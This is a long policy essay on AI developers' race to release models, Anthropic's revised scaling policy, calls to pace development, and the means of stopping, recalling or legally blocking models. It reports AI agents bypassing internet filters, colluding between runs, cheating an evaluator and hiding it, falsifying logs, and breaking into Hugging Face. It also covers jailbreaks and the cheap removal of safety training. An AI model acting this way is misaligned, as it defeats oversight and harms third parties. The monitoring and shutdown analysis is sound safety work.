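Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually send it on to the next stage, because later trials exist to screen out dangerous drugs. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

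Another objection is that much historical progress came from people who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes it further. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful defiance better than failed defiance, and that older societies may have been so deferential that some defiance was an improvement.

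A vote among the five developers leans towards release, because a company that decided years ago that frontier models were too dangerous to build wouldn't be one of them. The vote also excludes the people who would bear the harm.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company said at the time that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge.

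Anthropic's reasoning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is close to the race model. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

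Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models, meaning those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

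Anthropic does not promise to wait if a careless rival is close behind, which is also when the leading developer in Armstrong and colleagues' model cuts its precautions. The two promises Anthropic does make depend on evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it often won't have enough to know which situation it is in.

Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. It added that one company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that called the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

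The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily have thought it was binding.

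Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could require costly safeguards or a pause. They wanted the company to be honest about what it would do rather than make a promise it probably wouldn't keep. But they worried that other companies would weaken their own promises and use Anthropic as an excuse.

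Anthropic's revision of its policy is good evidence that rivalry limited what a developer known for caution would promise. It isn't evidence that Anthropic released a dangerous model early, because the company kept its existing safeguards. The revision also makes such promises less useful to rivals, who can't plan around a pledge that the developer can rewrite. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

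Competition had earlier helped to spread precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". It seems to work for measures that barely weaken a developer's competitive position, such as publishing a framework or filtering questions about biological weapons. A long pause weakens that position much more, and under version 3.0 of its framework Anthropic will try hard to match a rival's better safeguard but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

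### Calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of competing AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

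Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories asked for the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, not for a pause. Their request still supports premise 4, because people who thought their own company could safely slow down whenever it wished would have had less reason to ask a government for help.

Amodei went further in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to match this commitment, while Musk, who runs xAI, posted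 "Dario is right". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models.

An executive risks little by supporting a slowdown that may never happen, and doing so makes the company look responsible. Letting in outside evaluators is a stronger sign of commitment, because they could embarrass the company. But Altman and Amodei promised only to let outsiders observe, and neither gave up a release date. Zuckerberg's example is evidence on the other side, since Meta apparently delayed a model without any agreement with its rivals.

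### OpenAI's pauses and the release it shelved

OpenAI's conduct in August and September 2026 is the best evidence that AI companies are not simply racing to release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks, reinforcement learning intended for products, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

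On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in its new safeguards.

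A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Different motives probably explain the training pauses and the shelved release. Customers don't see a training run, so fear of losing them is a poor explanation for stopping one. A company whose agents are getting onto the internet without permission has to contain them, whatever its rivals are doing. Altman also called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", Axios reports. Further break-ins would have brought more angry victims, possible lawsuits and attention from legislators. All of these were reasons to pause training, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

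Concern about customers better explains why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that uses an agent to fix its own software doesn't want to have to explain why the agent attacked someone else's, and it might be liable for the damage. OpenAI also gave up only the improvement over GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, and releasing the new version could have damaged the reputation of both.

A developer can therefore stop work and withhold a product without a rival doing the same, at least for a while. But OpenAI paused training after something had visibly gone wrong. The premise is about competitive pressure before anyone knows of any harm, when the developer has only an uncertain test result to weigh against a launch date. The shelved release is closer to that case, since internal tests were enough to stop it.

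OpenAI paused only briefly before producing GPT-6.2 Astra. The new model's greater evaluation awareness made its good behaviour in tests harder to trust than GPT-6 Astra's.

The wider industry was also still pressing ahead with more advanced models in December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Nvidia had signed an accord with President Trump in September, but it was voluntary and mostly concerned auditors. Members of Congress had drafted several bills but had not agreed on what a final law should contain.

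### Rivalry between the United States and China

Congress could order every American developer to wait, but nobody can order both the United States and China to wait. Enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' term for how much a team minds a rival winning, is also probably higher between the two countries than between American companies. An OpenAI researcher can take a job at Anthropic if Anthropic wins, whereas each government may see the other's success as a threat to its security.

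Many people who want a slowdown share this concern. The programmer Willison (2026) reports that shortly before the pacing letter appeared, Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. AP says that Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, partly because he considers the industry critical for global competition.

Whether American developers could pause without falling behind depends on the size of their lead. If the lead is six months, they could delay by five and stay ahead. But if they have misjudged it and the true lead is three months, the same delay would put them two months behind. Governments keep their best systems secret, so an estimate of the lead could easily be wrong by three months.

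*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that a long, enforced worldwide pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware could reduce the risk significantly. A pause on large training runs in the West alone, while factories kept making new chips, would have more ambiguous effects. Chinese developers could catch up during the pause, and when it ended, Western developers would have a larger stock of chips and might make several months' progress very quickly.

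The United States and China have started to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange was due by November.

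A channel for reporting incidents could be useful even if neither country slows down. After OpenAI documented the Medicare break-in, it took 29 days to tell Australia, a friendly country. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a delay like that could lead Beijing to mistake an accident for an attack. But agreeing to report accidents is much easier than agreeing to hold back a model that might be a military advantage.

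### Could rivals agree to wait?

People often call the developers' problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by releasing, whether the other releases or delays, although both would be better off if both delayed than if both released. The table gives one developer's payoffs in a made-up example.

| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | 3 | 0 |
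| Developer releases | 4 | 1 |

An agreement to delay won't hold here without a penalty, because a developer gains 1 by breaking it. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be more than 2.

But suppose that releasing alone is worth only 2, because the developer would suffer from its own accident. With these figures, each developer prefers to delay if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to delay too. Inspectors could then make an agreement work without fines, by reassuring each developer that the other will delay.

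Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors and Altman's offer to match Anthropic on evaluators both make sense in the second situation. Google and OpenAI employees used similar reasoning in a letter about military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they accused the US government of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and said this worked only if none of them knew where the others stood.

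There is a precedent for a voluntary pause. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. AI companies would find a pause harder, because the biologists stopped for less than a year and had no investors expecting a product.

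Some campaigners want a much broader halt. AP reports that the group Irreplaceable, inspired by the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, wants to stop all frontier AI development to give Congress time to write good laws. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Both proposals would rely on the government to impose them on every developer.

Antitrust law is one obstacle to an agreement among developers to delay a release. The United States forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to keep products off the market may look like one. A safety motive is not a sure defence. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument and said the association should take it to Congress. Developers can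 still share safety research, pause independently, or ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

Verification is another obstacle to a pause, because rivals can easily see whether a company has put a new model on sale, but not whether it is training one or using one internally. A pause that covered only public releases might therefore increase secrecy. After six months, each company could have a much more capable model that no outsider had examined. A pause on training would need inspectors with access to the data centres and computing records of every serious competitor.

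A pause by every developer could also help the leading companies keep their lead while they continue to sell their existing models. These companies can also support safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Quartz read one of Amodei's earlier essays on the dangers of AI as partly a "positioning statement" for his own company. Anthropic says that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but it also wants to stop rivals from training on its models' answers, which would protect its profits as well as public safety.

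Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should merge to make the race safer. With fewer developers, there would be less pressure to hurry and less chance of one overly optimistic developer releasing something dangerous, but each remaining developer would have more power. A pause could also concentrate power, but the risk would be lower if the pause had a fixed end date and any developer, large or small, could resume by meeting the same published safety conditions. The companies that were ahead when the pause began shouldn't be able to extend it or set those conditions themselves.

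## What it takes to stop or recall a released system

Premise 5 is that once harm appears, nobody can stop the system in time. A developer that delays release, with or without its rivals, must still notice any fault that appears afterwards, work out the cause, decide what to do and cut off the system before the damage spreads. Cutting it off is usually the easiest of these steps if the model runs on the developer's own computers.

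### Five kinds of stop

A call to "shut down" a released AI system can mean several actions, which differ in how much users lose and how easily the developer can reverse them.

| Kind of stop | What the developer does | What users lose | How the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halts a training run, an agent or a service for a time | The service, until it restarts | Restart it |
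| Restriction | Blocks some users, tasks or tools, or limits how much people can use the model | Part of the service | Lift the limit |
| Rollback | Replaces the current version with an earlier one | Whatever the newer version did better | Reinstall the newer version |
| Recall | Withdraws the model from people who already have access | The model, though they may get a substitute | Restore access |
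| Permanent retirement | Ends the service for good, and may delete the weights | The model | Only possible if somebody kept the weights |

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an early and detailed list of measures a developer can take after release. Most are restrictions, such as banning a user, capping the number of requests per hour, stopping an agent from browsing the web, or filtering out answers that look like malware or the genome of a virus. A cap on requests slows down someone flooding the internet with false stories, but it does little against someone who needs a single answer about a virus, for which a filter works better.

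A rollback helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. When the developer can't tell whether it does, O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing several versions at once. Their most drastic measures include cutting the power to the computers that run the model and destroying the model. Destroying the model removes evidence that investigators may need, so a developer that has already cut off all access has little reason to destroy it quickly.

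### From the first sign to the repair

Suppose a hospital's appointment agent starts cancelling some patients' scans by mistake. People have to complete five steps to deal with it:

1. **Notice the problem.** A patient complains, or software that checks the agent's records flags an unusual number of cancellations.
2. **Understand it.** Engineers work out whether the agent, the hospital's database or a hacker is cancelling the scans, and whether other hospitals have the same problem.
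3. **Decide what to do.** Somebody with the authority chooses between, say, taking away the agent's power to cancel and shutting it down everywhere.
4. **Carry out the decision.** Engineers cut the agent's access, and the hospital switches to its backup, such as staff with telephones.
5. **Repair the damage.** The hospital finds the patients and rebooks them, and the developer fixes the fault before restoring the service.

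O'Brien and colleagues cover the same topics in four stages, adapted from American government guidance on computer security. In the first stage, preparation, the developer should decide which signs will trigger which response, who will be in charge, and what customers will use in place of the model. Its contracts should also warn customers that it may restrict the model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a later report from the same institute, adds that these measures depend on continuous monitoring and records.

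A developer may need outsiders for the first step, which is learning that something is wrong. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' imagined cases, a company raises the hourly limit on requests to its model. Users find that agents built on the model now work well instead of stalling after a few minutes. The company's security team then learns from press reports that one group is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The team restores the old limit for everyone except a few critical customers, such as emergency services. The company takes several months to identify the culprits and add further protections before it raises the limit again.

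Software can impose some restrictions automatically when harm would spread faster than people could meet to discuss it. But the software responds only to dangers that somebody has defined in advance, so people also need to be able to impose the same restrictions by hand.

### The cost of noticing late

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 consequential actions an hour, such as sending payments or changing files, and 0.1% of these, or one an hour, are harmful. If nobody notices for 60 days, the agents take 1,440 harmful actions, plus one more if the company then needs an hour to switch them off.

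Sixty days is a realistic figure, given that OpenAI took 55 days to find and document its agent's break-in at Medicare. Anthropic took at least 11 weeks to find the earliest of the break-ins that Claude models committed during tests. According to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, that break-in happened in April, and Anthropic found it in a review of 141,006 test runs that it began only after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July.

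In the example, noticing the harm twice as fast would prevent 720 harmful actions, while making the off-switch instant would prevent one. The company can notice sooner by checking more of its agents' actions. If reviewers check a random 1% of the actions, or ten an hour, and recognise half of the harmful ones they see, they will take an average of 200 hours, or about eight days, to find the first. If they check 10%, the average falls to 20 hours.

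Software can check every action, but people then have to sort through its alarms. Suppose an AI system takes about 1,000 actions an hour, one of them harmful, and the software catches half of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about ten false alarms an hour and one true alarm every two hours, so about one alarm in 21 will be real. A busy security team could easily dismiss that one, and the company would then have evidence of the fault without understanding it.

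Shutdown speed matters more when detection is already fast. If a company notices a fault within five minutes but needs an hour to cut off its agents, most of the damage happens in that hour. Shutdown speed also matters when harm multiplies. If an agent spreads malicious code and the number of infected computers doubles every hour, one more hour adds as many infections as the whole attack up to that point.

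Neither fast detection nor a fast off switch helps much against a single catastrophic act. If the first harmful thing an agent does is cut off a city's power, there is no earlier harm for anyone to notice. The company has to prevent the act, for example by making the agent wait for a person's approval. If only 1% of the agents' actions could cause a catastrophe, people would have to approve ten an hour, which is manageable, but somebody has to know in advance which 1% to check. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that letting a system act faster than people can respond is an irreversible decision, and they would require two people to approve it beforehand.

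### A fault that users noticed at once

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had a fault that was unusually easy to notice, and users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

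OpenAI later said that some of its expert testers had found the new version slightly off. But automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update and afterwards called this the wrong decision.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so a fault that appeared in ordinary conversation was visible to a great many of them. OpenAI could also reverse the update without withdrawing ChatGPT. But the rollback changed only the chatbot's later responses, so it could not help anyone who had already quit a job on its advice.

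### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working inside OpenAI and ran on models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Because the agents were internal, they had no customers who could complain about them.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* is the first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. It covers an incident from May to July, when OpenAI was training AI agents and testing their hacking ability. The agents got around limits on their internet access and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's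 systems. No person directed the individual steps. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on the panel's brief, recount that OpenAI engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt a service that the agents had been misusing and wiped the message board they had set up. But it did not change whatever had led the agents to build the board, and they built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

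The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Reuters' sources, as cited by the Croatian outlet Advance. Hugging Face stopped it, disclosed it and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its system was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI controlled the models behind the attack and could probably have cut them off on the first day if it had known what they were doing.

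The known damage was limited. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, but that the company had found no evidence of changes to its public models.

The panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It concluded that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or make any recommendations.

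*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, gives two explanations. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's finding that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once.

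These explanations call for different remedies. If poor security was the main cause, OpenAI could prevent most repeats by isolating its tests properly and investigating alarms promptly. If more capable agents can get around each new barrier, these fixes will work only for a while. The rebuilt message board is some evidence for the second explanation. But the safeguards were so weak that the incident doesn't show how the agents would have done against good ones, so the press release's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" is too strong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* also points out that METR's review was meant to be brief and cover a specific set of questions, not to fully investigate the root cause.

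### What an off-switch cannot reach

When a provider cuts off a hosted model, the model produces nothing new, but the effects of its agents' actions remain. Mondaq reports that in one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, which taking it off the site could not undo. An agent might also leave behind a new account, a stolen password or a program that runs every night, all of which keep working after the model is off.

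To clean up after an agent, engineers need a complete record of what it did, and they should keep that record where the agent can't alter it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the agents in the July incident falsified their own activity logs.

A developer that has published a model's weights can't prevent new harm, because every private copy keeps working. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework because developers mostly can't enforce restrictions on them.

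Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. A hosted model's filters run on the provider's computers, so someone who runs their own copy can leave them out. Safety training is part of the weights, but more training can undo it. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

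Stolen or leaked weights are hard to recall. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. A thief who keeps the weights secret is even harder to deal with, because the developer may not know about the theft and has no record of what the thief does with the model.

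A leaked model can force another company to withdraw its own. In a second hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to devise prompts that get past the filters of a more capable hosted model. Its provider can't block the prompts fast enough, and the model gives out dangerous biological information. The provider considers keeping the service open for trusted customers but shuts it down for everyone, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It restores access only after training its defences against a copy of the leaked model.

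Once weights are public, cloud companies can still refuse to run the model, and hospitals and banks can repair the software flaws it is good at finding. These measures reduce the number of people who can misuse the model and the damage they can do, but they don't stop a determined attacker with enough computers. Premise 5 is therefore close to literally true of open weights. For a hosted model, it holds mainly when people notice or understand the harm too late, or when a single act causes most of the damage.

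### Who inside a company can order a stop

An off-switch is useless if nobody has the authority to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is the ability to stop the system, from institutional control, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide on a stop. To have control, in their view, a person must be able to detect serious problems, challenge and reverse decisions, and stop the system. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. An engineer who can only write a memo about a problem doesn't have control in this sense.

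Who should decide depends on how quickly the decision must be made. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a release over safety concerns. A committee can consider a launch over several weeks, but it can't easily meet at three in the morning if an AI agent is breaking into a company's systems. For emergencies, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a security team that works around the clock and passes serious cases to the company's head of security.

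Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. They also propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. An AI company could adapt both ideas by letting the engineer on duty suspend an agent for a few hours, after which a senior person would have to approve a restart. A false alarm would cause little disruption, and the agent would not restart by default if nobody responded. The company could also carry out an outside order, such as the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, more easily if it had already decided who does what.

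Companies that use agents need the same arrangements, beginning with a list of the agents they have. In a 2026 survey that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, 82% of organisations had discovered agents that nobody had approved, and only a fifth had a procedure for retiring them. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat these figures as rough because the survey was done for a company that sells control tools. They want every agent to have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, after which it stops unless somebody renews it.

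To check whether a company has such control, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for four things: a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that the company has either used or tested under independent observation. They call an untested stop authority "a claim, not a fact", and say that a company that has neither used nor tested its stop should disclose this.

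OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took a day, which is some evidence of how quickly the company could cut off a model that millions of customers are using. Its training pauses in 2026 are evidence that somebody there can stop a training run, but they are little evidence of how quickly it could withdraw a released model.

A company can also rehearse its response by making a test agent misbehave harmlessly, without warning the security team, and timing each step from the first sign of trouble to the restored service. A single rehearsal may reveal that the engineer on duty lacks the right password or that a customer's backup doesn't work. But even after 20 successful rehearsals in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, by the same reasoning as for a clean test record. A rehearsal with a scripted agent also can't show what would happen with an agent that hides its actions. The UN panel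 left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

Counting stops is a poor way to compare companies, because many stops may mean that a company is vigilant or that its earlier checks are bad. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather count the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. They disclose that three of them work on tools for such reviews, which gives them an interest in companies keeping these records. Their case for testing a stop is convincing even without those tools, since fire drills work on the same principle.

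### People who depend on the system

A company that shuts down its system at every alarm will harm the people who rely on it. Patients may miss treatment if a hospital's booking agent goes offline, and a security team may lose its best tool in the middle of an attack. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a shutdown could cost lives in some industries. They also worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more products depend on them. Hardly anyone had had time to build anything on the chatbot Tay when Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, or on the science model Galactica when Meta withdrew it after three days because it made things up.

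When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people had come to rely on GPT-4o, and users protested, some because the change disrupted their work and others because they had grown attached to the model's manner. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying customers, and it returned soon afterwards. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

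OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o almost at once after protests, even though it had complete technical control of the model and a replacement ready. The removal wasn't a response to an emergency, so the case doesn't show that protests would defeat a safety recall. But a developer that expects such a reaction may hesitate to withdraw a popular model on uncertain evidence.

The more harm a stop would do, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Suppose a fault would do 1,000 units of harm, and a shutdown that prevented it would do 100 units of harm to users. The shutdown is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that the fault is real. A narrow restriction that prevented the same harm but did only 10 units of harm to users would be worthwhile above 1%. In the earlier example, one alarm in 21 is real, so the chance is about 5%. The company should therefore restrict its agents at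 once and shut them down only if it finds more evidence.

The objection is a reason to make stops narrower and less disruptive, but not necessarily rarer. A hospital could fall back on an older model without the same fault, or on staff who have practised working without the agent. A provider could block everyone except vetted security teams, unless attackers are likely to take over those teams' accounts. Engineers should also time the stop carefully so that, for example, an agent moving patients' records isn't shut off after it has deleted the old copy but before it has saved the new one.

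A hospital that runs its own copy of an open model can keep using it even if the developer suddenly decides to withdraw it. The hospital can still switch off its copy, though it may have to find faults without the developer's help. Some hospitals will value this continued access highly, but the same release gives attackers copies that nobody can recall.

Some work may be too important to depend on a model that its developer might have to withdraw. O'Brien and colleagues include among their measures a ban on using a model where its failure or removal could do serious harm. A hospital that couldn't manage its urgent appointments by hand for even a day should build up that ability before giving the job to an agent.

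## Who has the legal power to block, restrict or recall a model

A developer can usually cut off a model that runs on its own computers, but it may not want to because it thinks the evidence of danger is weak or fears losing customers to a rival. Someone outside the company then needs the legal power to make it act, and must use that power in time. By December 2026 the US government had caused one company to withdraw two models, the European Commission had gained the power to recall models, and members of Congress had proposed several new powers.

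### Four legal powers

A government can control a release in four main ways. The table gives a reasonable minimum standard for each, which existing laws often don't meet.

| Power | Evidence | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Test results and safeguards that meet a published standard | A fixed number of weeks for the decision | The developer can challenge a refusal, but the model stays unreleased meanwhile |
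| Conditions on release | A specific danger that the condition would reduce | A date when the condition ends unless officials renew it | The developer can challenge the condition while obeying it |
| Emergency suspension | Credible signs of severe harm, even if incomplete | An end date a few days away | A hearing within days, after the suspension starts |
| Recall | Strong evidence that a fault is real and that a narrower measure would fail | Enough time for customers to switch, unless waiting is dangerous | A hearing before the recall, unless a suspension is already in place |

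Prior approval means a developer may not release a model until an outside body permits it. If officials do nothing, a model awaiting approval stays off the market, and a model already on sale stays in use. American drug law uses both defaults. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after submitting its plan unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it.

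Tests can't prove that a model is safe, so an agency that demanded proof would have to refuse every application. An agency could instead check whether the developer ran the required tests, how often the model failed them, whether the safeguards withstood attack, and whether the developer could withdraw the model. Approval would mean only that the developer had taken the required precautions. Cohen and colleagues would reject this approach for long-term planning agents, because they think no valid safety test exists for such agents, but it seems workable for most of today's models.

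An emergency suspension has to begin before the evidence is complete, so it should be short. American law lets the health secretary immediately suspend approval of a drug that is an imminent hazard, and the manufacturer then gets a prompt hearing. The government used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug linked to deaths.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, citing Axios, reports that the Trump administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the models unless the department licensed that access. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

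The department used export-control law, which normally keeps sensitive technology from going abroad but can also treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that offers a model over the internet usually doesn't know its customers' nationalities, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that all customers had lost access. They could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

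The government was worried that a jailbreak, apparently reported by Amazon, could open Fable 5's hacking abilities to people the government hadn't approved. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national-security defences, possibly within a few weeks.

Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restored some access on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls on 30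 June, 18 days after imposing them.

Transformer agreed that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but it called this decision "entirely arbitrary". The government used a law written for another purpose, without a formal test or published threshold. Because it acted after the release, it disrupted customers everywhere. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so outsiders found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to punish the company.

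These criticisms of the process are strong, but they don't show that the decision was wrong. If the jailbreak made serious attacks much easier, 18 days without a new model was a small loss, especially as customers still had Opus 4.8. But hospitals and banks also lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. To judge the decision, outsiders would need to know how much help the jailbreak gave an attacker, and how much of that help older models already provided.

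The case shows that a provider can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours of a government order. Withdrawal was easier because the models had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on them. The case is also weak evidence about open weights, because Anthropic could not have recalled copies that other people had downloaded, and American export rules generally exempt technology that is already public.

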